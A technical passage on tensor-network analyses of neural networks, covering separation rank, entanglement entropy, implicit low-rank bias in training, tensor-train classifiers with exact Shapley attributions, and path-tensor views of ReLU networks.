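In an image of 32 × 32 pixels, with one pixel per patch, two features, and the usual 2 × 2 pooling windows, a checkerboard split divides all 256 first-layer windows. With at least two channels, the separation rank is then typically at least 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. If the image is split into top and bottom halves instead, each quadrant lies entirely on one side, so the rank can't exceed the number of channels in the last hidden layer, which might be 100. A shallow network's separation rank is at most its number of channels, whichever split is used.

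Square windows thus suit data in which nearby pixels depend on each other more than distant ones do, as in natural images. Other windows allow high ranks for other splits. For example, if each window joins a position to its left-right, top-bottom and diagonal reflections, the split into top and bottom halves divides every window and can have an exponentially high rank, but many interleaved splits are limited to low ranks.

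Cohen and Shashua tested this in 2016 on synthetic images of 32 × 32 black or white pixels, each showing a distorted oval with holes. One task was to judge how closed the oval was, measured as its pixel count divided by its pixel count after a standard operation that fills small gaps. The other was to judge its left-right symmetry, measured as the fraction of the oval that overlaps its mirror image. For each task, the 40% of images with the highest values formed one class and the 40% with the lowest formed the other. The networks trained on 20,000 images and had between 8 and 128 channels per hidden layer.

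Square pooling did clearly better on closedness, which depends on neighbouring pixels, and mirror pooling did clearly better on symmetry. The same pattern appeared when they replaced product pooling with ReLU units and either average or maximum pooling. Shallow networks did worse:

| Shallow network | Closedness | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Product pooling, 4,096 channels | about 62% | about 77% |
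| ReLU with average pooling | about 58% | about 55% |
| ReLU with maximum pooling | chance | chance |

These figures hold for the training images as well as the test images, so the shallow networks failed to fit even the training images. The experiment compares the trained networks' accuracies, not their separation ranks, so it supports the advice on pooling more directly than it supports the explanation through ranks.

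### The same quantity as quantum entanglement

Physicists describe the state of N quantum particles by a tensor with one mode per particle. If the particles are split into two groups, the groups are entangled when the tensor's matricisation for that split has rank above 1. *Deep Learning and Quantum Entanglement* (Levine, 2017) uses the correspondence between these tensors and those of convolutional networks to apply measures of entanglement to the networks.

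Some of these measures, unlike the rank, depend on the sizes of the components. Let σ₁, σ₂, … be the singular values of the matricisation, and let p_r be σ_r² divided by the sum of the squared singular values. The entanglement entropy is −Σ p_r log p_r. It is 0 for a single product and log R for R equal singular values, so the δδ tensor has entropy 0 for {1,2}|{3,4} and 2 log M for {1,3}|{2,4}.

For a trained network, the sizes are usually more informative than the rank. Cohen and Shashua prove that the separation rank takes its maximum possible value for almost all weights, so the exact rank after training usually reflects the architecture rather than what the network has learned. A score can also have a very high separation rank and still be close to a single product. The entropy, by contrast, barely changes if a tiny component appears or disappears. The shares p_r also give the score's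 distance to the nearest single product, which is √(1 − p₁) times the norm of the score if the features are orthonormal.

The tensor network diagram shows how the number of channels limits entanglement. As explained in the background section, the product of the bond dimensions along a cut bounds the rank of the matricisation, so the cut with the smallest product gives the tightest bound. In the four-patch network, separating patches 1 and 2 from patches 3 and 4 requires cutting one line with r₁ values. Separating 1 and 3 from 2 and 4 requires cutting two lines with r₀ values each, one within each pair. With M = r₀ = 100 and r₁ = 10, the bounds are 10 and 10,000. Raising r₁ to 50 raises the first bound to 50 and leaves the second unchanged. Widening the later layers therefore helps the network relate distant regions, while widening the early layers mostly helps it relate neighbouring ones.

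Levine proposes choosing channel numbers this way and reports supporting experiments in networks with ReLU and max pooling. *Quantum Entanglement in Deep Learning Architectures* (2018) also derives upper bounds on entanglement from minimal cuts.

The entropies for a range of splits would show which regions of the input a trained network's score combines. They have an advantage over the hidden channels because they depend only on the score function, once the features are orthonormal, whereas one can often replace the channels with equivalent combinations. But the entropies don't identify any of the features involved. A high entropy between the left and right halves of a face could come from comparing eyes, edges or skin colour.

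The functions g_r and h_r don't fill this gap, because mixing the g_r with any invertible matrix and the h_r with the matching inverse leaves the score unchanged. A singular value decomposition picks out one choice if the singular values are all different, but for the δδ tensor and the split {1,3}|{2,4} they are all equal. One also has to decide which splits to examine, since even 16 patches allow 32,767.

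### What gradient descent tends to learn

A network that can represent high separation ranks may still learn low ones. Noam Razin, Asaf Maman and Nadav Cohen study this in *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Implicit regularisation is the tendency of training to find simple solutions among those that fit the data, even when the training objective does not reward simplicity.

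Their analysis follows one channel at one pooling step. This channel has a weight vector for each position that the step multiplies together, plus a vector of outgoing weights to the next layer. Together these L vectors form a local component, whose size σ is the product of their norms. Pooling in pairs gives L = 3. During training, the size changes at the rate

dσ/dt = L σ^(2 − 2/L) × ⟨−∇ℒ(W), C⟩.

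Here ℒ is the training loss as a function of the class tensor W, and C is the direction in which W changes as the component grows. The inner product is positive if a larger component would reduce the loss.

The equation assumes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and assumes that a component's vectors start with equal norms. Gradient flow keeps the differences between their squared norms constant, so all L norms stay equal to σ^(1/L). By the chain rule, each vector contributes a term containing the product of the squared norms of the other L − 1 vectors, which gives the power of σ in the equation. With small random starting weights, the differences are close to zero but not exactly zero, and Razin and colleagues prove an approximate version of the equation for that case.

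Large components therefore grow faster than small ones, and for L = 3 the effect is strong. Suppose one component starts at 0.001 and another at an eighth of that, and the inner product stays at 1 for both. When the first reaches 1, the second is still only about 0.00075. If both start a thousand times smaller, the second is at about one millionth when the first reaches 1. Once a few large components fit the data, the gradient shrinks and the rest grow very little.

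The number of components at a pooling step bounds the separation rank between each block joined at that step and the rest of the input. Razin and colleagues show that if all but a few components are small enough, the class tensor is close to a tensor with low ranks for all these splits. They call the list of these ranks the hierarchical tensor rank. In one experiment, they trained a factorisation on some entries of an order-four tensor whose hierarchical ranks were all 5. The components grew one after another, and the reconstruction error was 0.005.

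The proof that training minimises the hierarchical rank is incomplete, because the paper does not show that the larger component stays at least as well aligned with the direction of steepest descent as the smaller one. There may also be no single simplest solution. The paper constructs problems in which two solutions fit the data and no rank of either can be lowered without raising another.

Low rank also differs from small weights or small entries. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, Razin's doctoral thesis, gives matrix problems in which gradient descent drives every norm towards infinity while the matrix approaches the lowest possible rank. A 2 × 2 matrix shows how low rank and small norms can conflict. Its top-right and bottom-left entries are 1, its bottom-right entry is 0, and its top-left entry is free. The singular values always multiply to 1, so as the free entry grows,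 one singular value grows and the other shrinks towards 0, which brings the matrix closer to rank 1. When the free entry is 100, the singular values are about 100 and 0.01.

For images, low hierarchical rank favors local interactions. If all the ranks in the list are 5, the separation rank between the two halves of the image is at most 5. But if the network pools patches in pairs, a split that separates the two patches of every pair can still have separation rank 5^(N/2), where N is the number of patches.

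### A regulariser for distant regions

Convolutional networks often fail at tasks that depend on distant parts of an image. The usual explanation is that the architecture can't represent the required functions. If the cause is instead that training favours solutions that rely on nearby parts of the image, changing the training objective might help without changing the architecture.

Razin and colleagues derive such a change from the case of rank 1. If a score is g(X_I) × h(X_J), its gradient with respect to the pixels in I is h(X_J) × ∇g(X_I). Changing the pixels in J can rescale or reverse this gradient but can't turn it in a new direction. Their regulariser penalises scores that behave this way:

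1. At each training step, choose two separate regions I and J at random.
2. Replace the pixels in J with those of another training image.
3. Compute the gradient with respect to the pixels in I before and after the replacement.
4. Add the absolute cosine of the angle between the two gradients, averaged over the batch and multiplied by a constant, to the loss.

The penalty discourages scores that are a single product, but a score with only two products can have perpendicular gradients, so a low penalty doesn't imply a high separation rank. The penalty handles sums better than separation rank does. For a score g(X_I) + h(X_J), the gradient in I doesn't depend on J, so the penalty is at its maximum even though the rank is 2.

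They tested the regulariser in 2022 on ResNet18 and ResNet34, two widely used convolutional networks. One task was to decide whether two CIFAR-10 photographs, placed up to 160 pixels apart on a blank background, belonged to the same category. The other, called Pathfinder, was to decide whether a dashed path connected two circles. As the gap or the path grew longer, the test accuracy of the unregularised ResNet18 fell to around 50%, chance level. The regulariser improved accuracy substantially on both tasks over five runs per setting. It also helped networks that already used weight decay or dropout, both standard regularisers.

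The architecture stayed the same, so an inability to represent the solution can't fully explain the original failures. The evidence that a bias towards low rank caused them is weaker. A ResNet is not a hierarchical tensor factorisation, so the theory applies to it only by analogy, and the penalty could help for other reasons, for example by forcing the network to use both photographs.

### Matching the network to the data

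The same ranks can describe a dataset. Suppose each label y is +1 or −1 and a network with a single class tensor W uses the sign of its score to predict the label. The average of y times the score is ⟨W, D⟩, where D is the average of y times the input tensor. If W has norm 1, this average is highest when W is proportional to D. If the architecture also limits W to rank R for some split, the average can't exceed the square root of the sum of the R largest squared singular values of D for that split. A network restricted to low ranks between distant regions can therefore get close to the optimum only if D has little entanglement between them.

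For example, suppose two distant patches each show one of ten templates, with y = +1 if they match. If half of the examples match, and all matching pairs are equally common, as are all non-matching pairs, then D has nine equal singular values. A class tensor of rank 1 then reaches at most a third of the highest average, and one of rank 4 at most two thirds. This average differs from accuracy, though. The score ½ − (d₁ − d₂)² has only rank 3 but has the correct sign for every pair.

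Razin also contributed to a NeurIPS 2023 paper that, according to *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, uses tools from quantum physics to characterise which data distributions suit locally connected networks. Each unit in these networks takes input from a small neighbourhood.

The thesis extends separation rank to graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules or social networks by passing information along the edges of a graph. For certain graph neural networks, the strength of the interaction they can model between a group of vertices and the rest depends mainly on the number of walks that start at the boundary between the two. In the thesis's experiments, graph networks performed better on tasks that required interactions across boundaries with more such walks. Razin used this result to design an algorithm that removes edges to save computation while preserving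 these walk counts as far as possible. It kept prediction accuracy markedly higher than the alternatives he tested.

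## Tensor-train classifiers and exact feature attributions

In the networks described so far, the class tensors follow from an architecture of layers and pooling steps. One can instead fix a simple input tensor, choose a format for the class tensors, and train the small tensors of that format directly. Stoudenmire and Schwab (2016) did this with tensor trains in *Supervised Learning With Quantum-Inspired Tensor Networks*. Such classifiers are less accurate than the best image models, but their structure makes it possible to compute some otherwise intractable quantities, including exact Shapley values, which are commonly used to explain single predictions.

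### A matrix for every pixel

Stoudenmire and Schwab map each grey pixel x_j, which runs from 0 for white to 1 for black, to the vector

φ(x_j) = (cos(πx_j/2), sin(πx_j/2)).

The input tensor is the outer product φ(x₁) ⊗ … ⊗ φ(x_N), so each class tensor has 2^N entries. For a purely black-and-white image, each class's score is a single entry of its tensor, as it was for images made of templates.

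With the class tensor in tensor-train form, the score becomes a product of matrices, one per pixel. Pixel j has two trained matrices G_j and H_j, and

M_j(x_j) = cos(πx_j/2) G_j + sin(πx_j/2) H_j,

s(x) = M₁(x₁) M₂(x₂) … M_N(x_N).

The first matrix has one row and the last has one column, so the product is a single number. To score several classes, one pixel gets a separate pair of matrices for each class, and the classes share the matrices for all other pixels.

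The remaining matrices have size m × m, where m is the bond dimension. A cut through the chain crosses only one shared index, so the separation rank between the pixels before and after the cut is at most m. Arranging an image's pixels in a line puts some neighbouring pixels far apart, so m must be large enough to carry the relevant information between them.

Stoudenmire and Schwab predict the class whose score has the largest absolute value, rather than the class with the largest score. Class a beats class b exactly when (s_a − s_b)(s_a + s_b) is positive, so the choice depends on both the sum and the difference of the two class tensors. Adding the same tensor to every class can therefore change the predictions, although it has no effect under the usual rule. Reversing the sign of one class tensor leaves the predictions unchanged.

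### Training by sweeping

The training method comes from an algorithm that physicists use to find the low-energy states of quantum systems. It changes two neighbouring tensors at a time:

1. Merge the tensors of two neighbouring pixels, one of which has the class index, into a single larger tensor.
2. For each training image, multiply out everything to the left and right of the pair. The scores are now linear in the merged tensor.
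3. Take a gradient step on the squared error, with a target score of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.
4. Split the merged tensor with a singular value decomposition, keep at most the m largest singular values, and move the class index one pixel along.

At the end of the chain, the procedure reverses direction. One can reuse the products from step 2 when moving to the next pair, so the computing time for a sweep grows linearly with the number of pixels and with m³. Step 4 can also discard every singular value below a threshold, which gives each link its own bond dimension.

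Stoudenmire and Schwab tested the method on MNIST handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. The test error was about 5% for m = 10 and 2% for m = 20. With m = 120, it fell to 0.97% (97 of 10,000 test images) after three sweeps. That model has at most 5.8 million parameters, while the ten class tensors it represents have about 10⁶⁰ entries.

The trained chain can be cut at any link. With a suitable change of basis on the shared indices, the left part computes at most m orthonormal features of the left pixels, the right part does the same for the right pixels, and a small matrix for each class combines them. The singular values of this matrix equal those of the full matricisation, which has 2⁹⁸ rows for a cut in the middle. The entanglement entropies of the previous section therefore take little computation for cuts along the chain, but splits whose two sides interleave along the chain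 still take a lot. For grey images, the entropies describe the class tensor more directly than they describe the score function, because the cosine and sine are not orthogonal functions of the grey level.

### Accuracy since 2016

An error below 1% on MNIST was a proof of concept. Newer models have improved on it modestly. Nie (2025), in *Deep Tree Tensor Networks*, gives these test accuracies, where Fashion-MNIST consists of small grey images of clothing:

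| Model | Structure | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPS Machine | tensor train | 98.80% | 89.70% |
| PEPS | two-dimensional grid | not given | 88.3% |
| aResMPS | tensor train with residual connections and ReLU | 99.07% | 91.42% |
| DTTN-S | tree | 99.30% | 92.36% |

aResMPS has no fixed class tensor because it uses ReLU units. DTTN-S, Nie's own model, does have one. Each of its stacked blocks applies two linear maps to its input, multiplies the results element by element, applies another linear map to the product, and adds the result to the input. Each block can therefore double the degree of the polynomial.

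DTTN-S is also one of the few tensor networks tested on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. It reached 77.2% accuracy, the same as Nie lists for ResNet-50, a convolutional network with twice as many parameters. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics of the current input, raised accuracy to 79.4% but removed the exact polynomial form. A larger normalised version reached 82.4%.

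With 44 blocks, the polynomial of DTTN-S can have degree 2⁴⁴, so its input tensor has about 18 trillion modes. The class tensors exist, but they have too many indices to list. The algorithms below are for tensor trains and don't cover this model, which is a tree whose leaves all carry copies of the same input. Large tests of other tensor networks remain scarce. Valverde, García Olaizola and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models*, find that the literature on supervised tensor networks still uses mostly small datasets such as MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

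### Shapley values

A Shapley value is a feature's share of one prediction, by a rule from game theory. Let V(S) be the average score when the features in a set S keep their values from the input x and the others come from a random example x′ of the data distribution P. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S w(|S|) × [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)], with w(k) = k!(n − k − 1)!/n!,

where the sum runs over all subsets S of the other n − 1 features. If one reveals the features of x one at a time, φ_i is the average change in V when feature i appears, taken over all possible orders. The values of all features add up to s(x) − V(∅), the score minus the average score.

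For 196 pixels, each φ_i is a sum over 2¹⁹⁵ subsets, about 5 × 10⁵⁸, so practical methods usually sample subsets or use approximations.

The two-pixel score x₁x₂ is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose each pixel is +1 or −1 equally often, and the two agree in 90% of the data. The average score V(∅) is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Fixing the first pixel and drawing the second at random gives an average of 0, and so does the reverse. At the input (1, 1), V({1, 2}) = 1, so

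φ₁ = ½(0 − 0.8) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.1,

and φ₂ is also 0.1. They add up to 1 − 0.8, as they should. If the pixels are independent instead, V(∅) is 0 and both values rise to 0.5. The classifier and the input are the same in both cases. An exact Shapley value is thus exact only relative to a chosen distribution.

It also contains less information about the classifier than the class tensor does. With independent pixels, the score ½(x₁ + x₂) also gives each pixel an attribution of 0.5 at (1, 1), although the pixels do not interact in this score.

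### From a sum to a contraction

The sum over subsets is itself a tensor inner product. For two features, put the case where feature 1 is hidden in the first row and the case where it is shown in the second, and treat feature 2 the same way in the columns. The weights for φ₁ and the values V at (1, 1) are then

½[[−1, −1], [1, 1]] and [[0.8, 0], [0, 1]],

and their inner product is 0.1. For n features both tensors have order n and 2ⁿ entries, so the rewriting helps only if they have compact factorisations.

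*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) gives these factorisations for features that take finitely many values. The tensor of values combines the model, the distribution and one switch per feature, which selects either x_i or x′_i. The tensor of weights is a tensor train for any model, because a weight depends only on how many features S contains and whether feature i is shown. The train can carry this information as a running count. Their version has bond dimension n².

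With independent pixels and a tensor-train classifier, the whole calculation fits in a few lines. Let A_j be the matrix M_j(x_j) for the image in question, and let B_j be the average of M_j over the data. V(S) is the product along the chain with A_j for the pixels in S and B_j for the rest. If one multiplies out the product of all the terms B_j + tA_j, the coefficient of tᵏ is the sum of V(S) over every subset of size k. Hence

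φ_i = Σ_k w(k) × the coefficient of tᵏ in [Π_{j<i} (B_j + tA_j)] (A_i − B_i) [Π_{j>i} (B_j + tA_j)].

For x₁x₂ with independent pixels, A_j = x_j and B_j = 0, so the product for φ₁ is t x₁x₂ and the formula gives ½x₁x₂, as before.

Working along the chain requires storing at most n vectors of m numbers. For n = 196 and m = 120, a single attribution takes about a billion multiplications, which a computer can do easily. The calculation can also handle correlated pixels if their distribution is a tensor train, but the bond dimensions of the classifier and the distribution then multiply.

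Marzouk and colleagues prove that the attributions for all possible inputs together form one tensor train, with an extra index for the feature. In that sense, even this local method has a global description. Writing out the tensor train naively would be wasteful because its bond dimension is the product of those of the model, the distribution and the weights. For the MNIST model with independent pixels, this product is 120 × 196², or about 4.6 million. The paper is theoretical and reports no running times.

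Tensor trains also allow parallel computation. The score is a product of matrices, so one can multiply neighbouring pairs simultaneously, then pairs of the results, and so on. Multiplying 196 matrices this way takes eight rounds. Marzouk and colleagues use this to show that, with enough processors, the time for exact Shapley values grows only as a power of log n. They extend the result to decision trees, ensembles of trees, linear models and linear recurrent networks by converting each into a tensor train.

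### Where exact attribution stays hard

Such a method is unlikely to exist for arbitrary tensor networks. A tensor network can encode a logical formula by giving a score of 1 to every true/false assignment that satisfies the formula and 0 to the others. Under uniformly random inputs, V(∅) is then the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. Since the Shapley values add up to s(x) − V(∅), anyone who could compute them quickly could also find V(∅) and count the formula's solutions. That counting problem is #P-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm exists for such problems.

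The same argument applies to binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Limiting the width of these networks makes exact attribution tractable, but limiting the depth does not, because one hidden layer is enough to encode a formula of the required kind.

A binarised neuron outputs +1 if at least R of its inputs match the signs of its weights, and −1 otherwise. A chain that reads the inputs one by one can compute this by keeping a count of the matches, up to R. For a first layer of W neurons, it needs W counts at once, which can take roughly R^W combinations of values. Later layers depend only on which first-layer neurons reached their thresholds, so they add comparatively little.

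Marzouk and colleagues convert such a network into a tensor train in time proportional to R^W times a polynomial in the depth and the input size. With R = 10, the first factor is 1,000 for W = 3 and 10⁵⁰ for W = 50, so the theorem gives no practical algorithm for networks of ordinary width. The problem is harder for networks with real-valued weights, since earlier work found that computing exact Shapley values is intractable even for a single sigmoid neuron with binary inputs.

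### Tensorising an ordinary network

Much of the work on tensor networks in deep learning aims instead to compress ordinary networks. Tensorising a layer means rearranging its weight matrix into a higher-order tensor and replacing that tensor with a tensor network. Hamreras, Singh and Orus (2025), in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, give the example of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. Writing each row and column number as three decimal digits turns the matrix into a tensor with six modes of size 10. At bond dimension 20, a chain of three tensors, each with one row digit and one column digit, needs 44,000 numbers instead of a million.

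This chain describes a single layer. The ReLU units between layers remain, so the whole network still has no fixed class tensor, and the Shapley value algorithm does not apply to it. The chain's modes are digits of neuron indices, which usually mean nothing on their own. Valverde and colleagues warn that interpretability guarantees for models built as tensor networks may not hold for tensorised models, and that the literature often overlooks the difference.

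Hamreras and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the inside of the tensorised layer could be interpreted. Applying its small tensors one after another is equivalent to applying a stack of sparse linear layers, and each index shared between tensors carries intermediate features that one can inspect like neurons. They tested this on MNIST with a network of two ordinary ReLU layers, followed by a tensorised layer with 128 inputs and 16 outputs and a linear classifier. The tensorised layer consisted of two tensors joined by an index with 32 values.

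Purity is calculated for each of the 32 features from the 100 test images with the highest activations and the 100 with the lowest. It is the share of the most common digit in whichever group is more uniform. Over five training runs the average purity was 0.83, and some features had a purity of 1. A control network replaced the tensorised layer with two dense linear layers that had 32 features between them. Its average purity was higher, at 0.93, and both networks were about 97.9% accurate. Changing the bond dimension between 10 and 32 had no clear effect on purity.

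The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the tensorised layer provides no compression. Its shared index takes 32 values, which is enough to represent any 128 × 16 matrix, and its two small tensors together have 3,072 entries, compared with 2,048 for the matrix. Second, each internal feature of the tensorised layer consists of 32 numbers per image, which Hamreras and colleagues averaged into one. The control needed no averaging, and this difference may account for some of the gap.

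In a second test, Hamreras and colleagues counted how many digits each feature responds to. They standardised the feature's ten average activations, one per digit, and counted those further from the mean than a threshold. At one standard deviation, nearly all features responded to several digits. At two, every feature that still responded did so to only one digit, but this largely follows from arithmetic, because two of ten numbers cannot both lie more than two standard deviations from the mean on the same side. The dense control gave nearly the same counts at every threshold.

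Hamreras and colleagues, two of whom work at the company Multiverse Computing, accept that tensorised layers are not inherently more class-selective than dense ones, but they argue that the internal indices and the equivalent ways of stacking a layer offer additional views of its computation. However, a change of basis on the shared index can alter every feature's purity without changing the layer's output, so the measured purities depend on the particular weights that training reached. Hamreras and colleagues leave to future work whether the additional views lead to better explanations of what a network does.

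## ReLU networks as tensor inner products

Most trained networks use ReLU units and max or average pooling, so their layers do not multiply out into class tensors as those of a product-pooling network do. Their scores can still be written as tensor inner products, with some limitations. One way is to record the scores of a finite set of inputs in a tensor, which leaves out all other inputs. Another is to sum over all paths through the network, which covers every input but makes part of the input tensor depend on the weights.

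### Scores on a grid of templates

*Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions* fixes M template patches t₁, …, t_M and considers images whose N patches are all templates. The grid tensor of class y records the score of every such image:

G^y(d₁, …, d_N) = s_y(t_{d₁}, …, t_{d_N}).

If e_d is the vector with a 1 in position d and zeros elsewhere, the predicted class of an image made of templates d₁, …, d_N is

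argmax_y ⟨G^y, e_{d₁} ⊗ … ⊗ e_{d_N}⟩.

One could write down such a table for any classifier, but the layers of a ReLU network also factorise it if one replaces multiplication in the usual formulas with a different operation.

Take the architecture with product pooling, add a ReLU after each linear map, and pool by the maximum instead of the product. The ReLU and the pooling together turn two numbers a and b into max(a, b, 0). The generalised tensor product does this to every pair of entries of two tensors A and B:

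(A ⊛ B)(i, j) = max(A(i), B(j), 0),

where i stands for all the indices of A and j for all those of B. As with ordinary products, the grouping does not matter when there are more than two tensors.

Let u^{i,z} be the vector of the M numbers that channel z of the first linear map gives at position i, one for each template. A network with one hidden layer of Z channels then has the grid tensors

G^y = Σ_z c^y(z) u^{1,z} ⊛ … ⊛ u^{N,z}.

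This is a generalised CP decomposition. Pooling in pairs gives a generalised hierarchical Tucker decomposition, which for four patches is

Φ^{1,γ} = Σ_α b^{1,γ}(α) u^{1,α} ⊛ u^{2,α}

Φ^{2,γ} = Σ_α b^{2,γ}(α) u^{3,α} ⊛ u^{4,α}

G^y = Σ_γ c^y(γ) Φ^{1,γ} ⊛ Φ^{2,γ}.

The two-pixel classifier is a small example. With one pixel per patch and the templates +1 and −1, a score of 1 for equal pixels and 0 for different ones has the grid tensor

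[[1, 0], [0, 1]] = 2 (1, 1) ⊛ (1, 1) − (0, 1) ⊛ (0, 1) − (1, 0) ⊛ (1, 0).

The three generalised products are [[1, 1], [1, 1]], [[0, 1], [1, 1]] and [[1, 1], [1, 0]]. The last two have rank 2, so a channel no longer corresponds to a rank-one tensor, and the number of channels no longer bounds the CP rank.

### Maximum pooling and average pooling

The same trick produces any grid tensor. Suppose a channel gives 0 for template d_i at position i and 1 for every other template there. After maximum pooling, its output is 0 for the arrangement (d₁, …, d_N) and 1 for all others. Subtracting it from the output of a channel that always gives 1 leaves a tensor with 1 at that arrangement and 0 elsewhere, and every grid tensor is a weighted sum of such tensors. *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions* concludes that 2M^N channels are always enough, so ReLU networks with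 maximum pooling are universal on the grid.

With average pooling they are not. A shallow network then adds up one function of each patch,

s(X) = h₁(x₁) + … + h_N(x_N),

and patches cannot interact. Even the two-pixel task is out of reach, for the same reason as with a linear classifier: the difference between the two class scores has the same total over the two images with equal pixels as over the two with different pixels. In a deep network with average pooling in pairs, the last step adds a function of one half of the image to a function of the other half, so the two halves never interact.

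Real convolutional layers use windows that span several positions. In a network with a single hidden layer, each term of the score depends only on the patches in one window. The paper uses this to bound the rank of the grid tensor and shows that the network is still not universal if each window covers less than about half of the image. For 1,024 positions and 100 templates, that includes every window of up to 511 positions. If the window covers the whole image, there is nothing to pool and the network is an ordinary fully connected one, which is universal. These proofs don't cover deep networks with wide, overlapping windows, which are the ones in common use.

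### A weaker advantage of depth

With maximum pooling, a deep network can still compute scores that a shallow one can match only if it is enormous. The paper's example resembles the pair tensor from the section on product pooling. Let channel γ of the first layer give 0 for template γ and 1 for the others. The network takes the maximum over two neighbouring patches in each channel, then adds up the M channels. The sum is M − 1 if the patches match and M if they don't. Later layers take the maximum of these sums, so the final score is M − 1 if every pair matches and M otherwise.

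This grid tensor has rank M^(N/2) when arranged as a matrix with the odd positions on the rows and the even positions on the columns. One channel of a shallow network contributes a matrix of rank at most MN/2, because its pooled rows and columns each take at most MN/2 different values. The shallow network therefore needs at least M^(N/2) × 2/(MN) channels. For 16 patches and 100 templates, this lower bound is about 1.25 × 10¹³, compared with 10¹⁶ for the pair tensor under product pooling.

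Such bounds fail only for a negligible set of weights under product pooling, but here they fail for a set with positive volume. Suppose that at every pooling step the first number is close to some positive constant and the second is close to zero. The maximum is then always the first number, so the score depends only on the first patch, and a shallow network with a single channel can reproduce it. Changing the weights slightly does not affect which number is larger, so the same holds for a neighbourhood of weights. A shallow network with product pooling also needs only one channel for these scores. However, a shallow ReLU network needs exponentially many channels to reproduce nearly any deep network with product pooling.

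To examine how often random weights fall into the easy set, the authors simulated 1,000 random deep networks at each of three widths, using 8 patches and 3 templates. As the width grew from 2 to 8 channels, the ranks moved towards 81, the highest possible value. They conjecture that the easy cases become rare in wide networks but have no proof.

The paper extends its lower bounds to approximation by using the singular values that a low-rank matrix cannot capture. The resulting bound is weak for the example above. The constant score M is off by 1 when all pairs match and exact otherwise, so with four patches and 100 templates it is wrong for one arrangement in 10,000. A shallow network can therefore have a tiny average error on the grid, although reproducing the score exactly would take many channels.

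### Between the templates

For a network with product pooling, the grid tensor determines the whole score function if the features are linearly independent and the templates are suitable, because one can solve for the class tensor and then compute the score of any image. For a ReLU network, the grid tensor does not always determine the score function, even under these conditions. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and each pixel x has the features max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), whose sum is |x|. With maximum pooling, one set of weights gives the score max(|x₁|, |x₂|) and another gives |x₁|. Both scores are 1 on all four images with pixels of ±1, so their grid tensors are identical, but at (0, 1) the first score is 1 and the second is 0.

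*Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions* assumes in several of its theorems that "covering" templates exist, meaning templates for which the scores off the grid are irrelevant for classification. This may be reasonable for counting channels, but it is much less convenient for interpretation, since people often want to know what a classifier does on unusual inputs.

### Summing over paths

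The other construction, which has no templates, comes from *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020). It starts from the fact that a ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it. For an input q, the output is q times a gate, which is 1 if q > 0 and 0 otherwise.

Consider a fully connected network without biases that has d − 1 hidden layers, weight matrices W₁, …, W_{d−1} and output weights w. Let g_l(x) be the vector of gates in layer l. The value of unit j in that layer is

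h_l(j) = g_l(j) Σ_i W_l(j, i) h_{l−1}(i), with h₀ = x.

Substituting each layer into the next gives a sum over all paths, where a path consists of one input entry i₀ and one unit i_l from each hidden layer. Each term is the product of the path's input entry, gates and weights. Lakshminarayanan and Singh call the product of the input entry and the gates the path feature, and the product of the weights the path value. They put the path features in one vector and the path values in another, and the inner product of the two vectors is the output.

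Arranging these vectors by the units on each path turns them into tensors of order d. The path values form

V(i₀, i₁, …, i_{d−1}) = W₁(i₁, i₀) × W₂(i₂, i₁) × … × w(i_{d−1}),

and the path features form a rank-one tensor, so

s(x) = ⟨V, x ⊗ g₁(x) ⊗ … ⊗ g_{d−1}(x)⟩.

In a network with several classes, each class c has its own output weights and so its own tensor V^c, while all classes share the gates. The network predicts argmax_c ⟨V^c, x ⊗ g₁(x) ⊗ … ⊗ g_{d−1}(x)⟩. To include biases, one can append a constant 1 to the input and reserve a unit in each layer to pass it on.

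The layers are once again a compact factorisation of the weight side. With two hidden layers, the diagram is

```
x --W1-- ● --W2-- ● -- w
         |        |
         g1       g2
```

where the dots are copy tensors. Removing x, g₁ and g₂ leaves V, which is a tensor train whose bond dimensions are at most the widths of the hidden layers. One of the networks that Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained on MNIST has four hidden layers of 128 units. For one class, its path tensor has about 210 billion entries, and about 150,000 weights determine all of them.

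A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to write out. Let the hidden units have weights (1, −1) and (1, 1), and let the output weights be (2, 1). With inputs on the rows and hidden units on the columns,

V = [[2, 1], [−2, 1]].

At x = (1, 2), the hidden units receive −1 and 3, so the gates are (0, 1). The input tensor is x ⊗ g = [[0, 1], [0, 2]], and its inner product with V is 1 + 2 = 3. Running the network directly gives the same result, 2 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3. At x = (2, 1), both gates are on, the input tensor is [[2, 2], [1, 1]], and the output is 4 + 2 − 2 + 1 = 5.

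### What the path tensor leaves out

V is fixed once training ends, but it does not determine the classifier. Suppose we reverse the signs of the first hidden unit's incoming weights, from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), and of its output weight, from 2 to −2. Every path through the unit now contains two reversed signs, so V stays the same. But the unit's gate is now on where it used to be off. At the input (1, 2), the unit receives 1 instead of −1, and the network's output falls from 3 to −2 + 3 = 1.

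If no weight is zero, these signs are the only missing information. Two networks of the same shape with the same V can then differ only by a rescaling of each hidden unit, with its outgoing weights scaled by the inverse factor. Positive factors change neither the gates nor the output, so only one sign per hidden unit remains unknown, or 512 signs for the MNIST network above.

The larger problem for a reader is that an entry of V gives the strength of a path but does not show when the path is active. To find out, one has to run the network or reason through all of its earlier layers. Some changes to the network do have simple effects on V. Removing a unit from the last hidden layer deletes one slice of V and leaves the rest unchanged for every input, because the output weights do not influence any gates. Removing a unit from an earlier layer can also switch gates in later layers.

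### The path kernel

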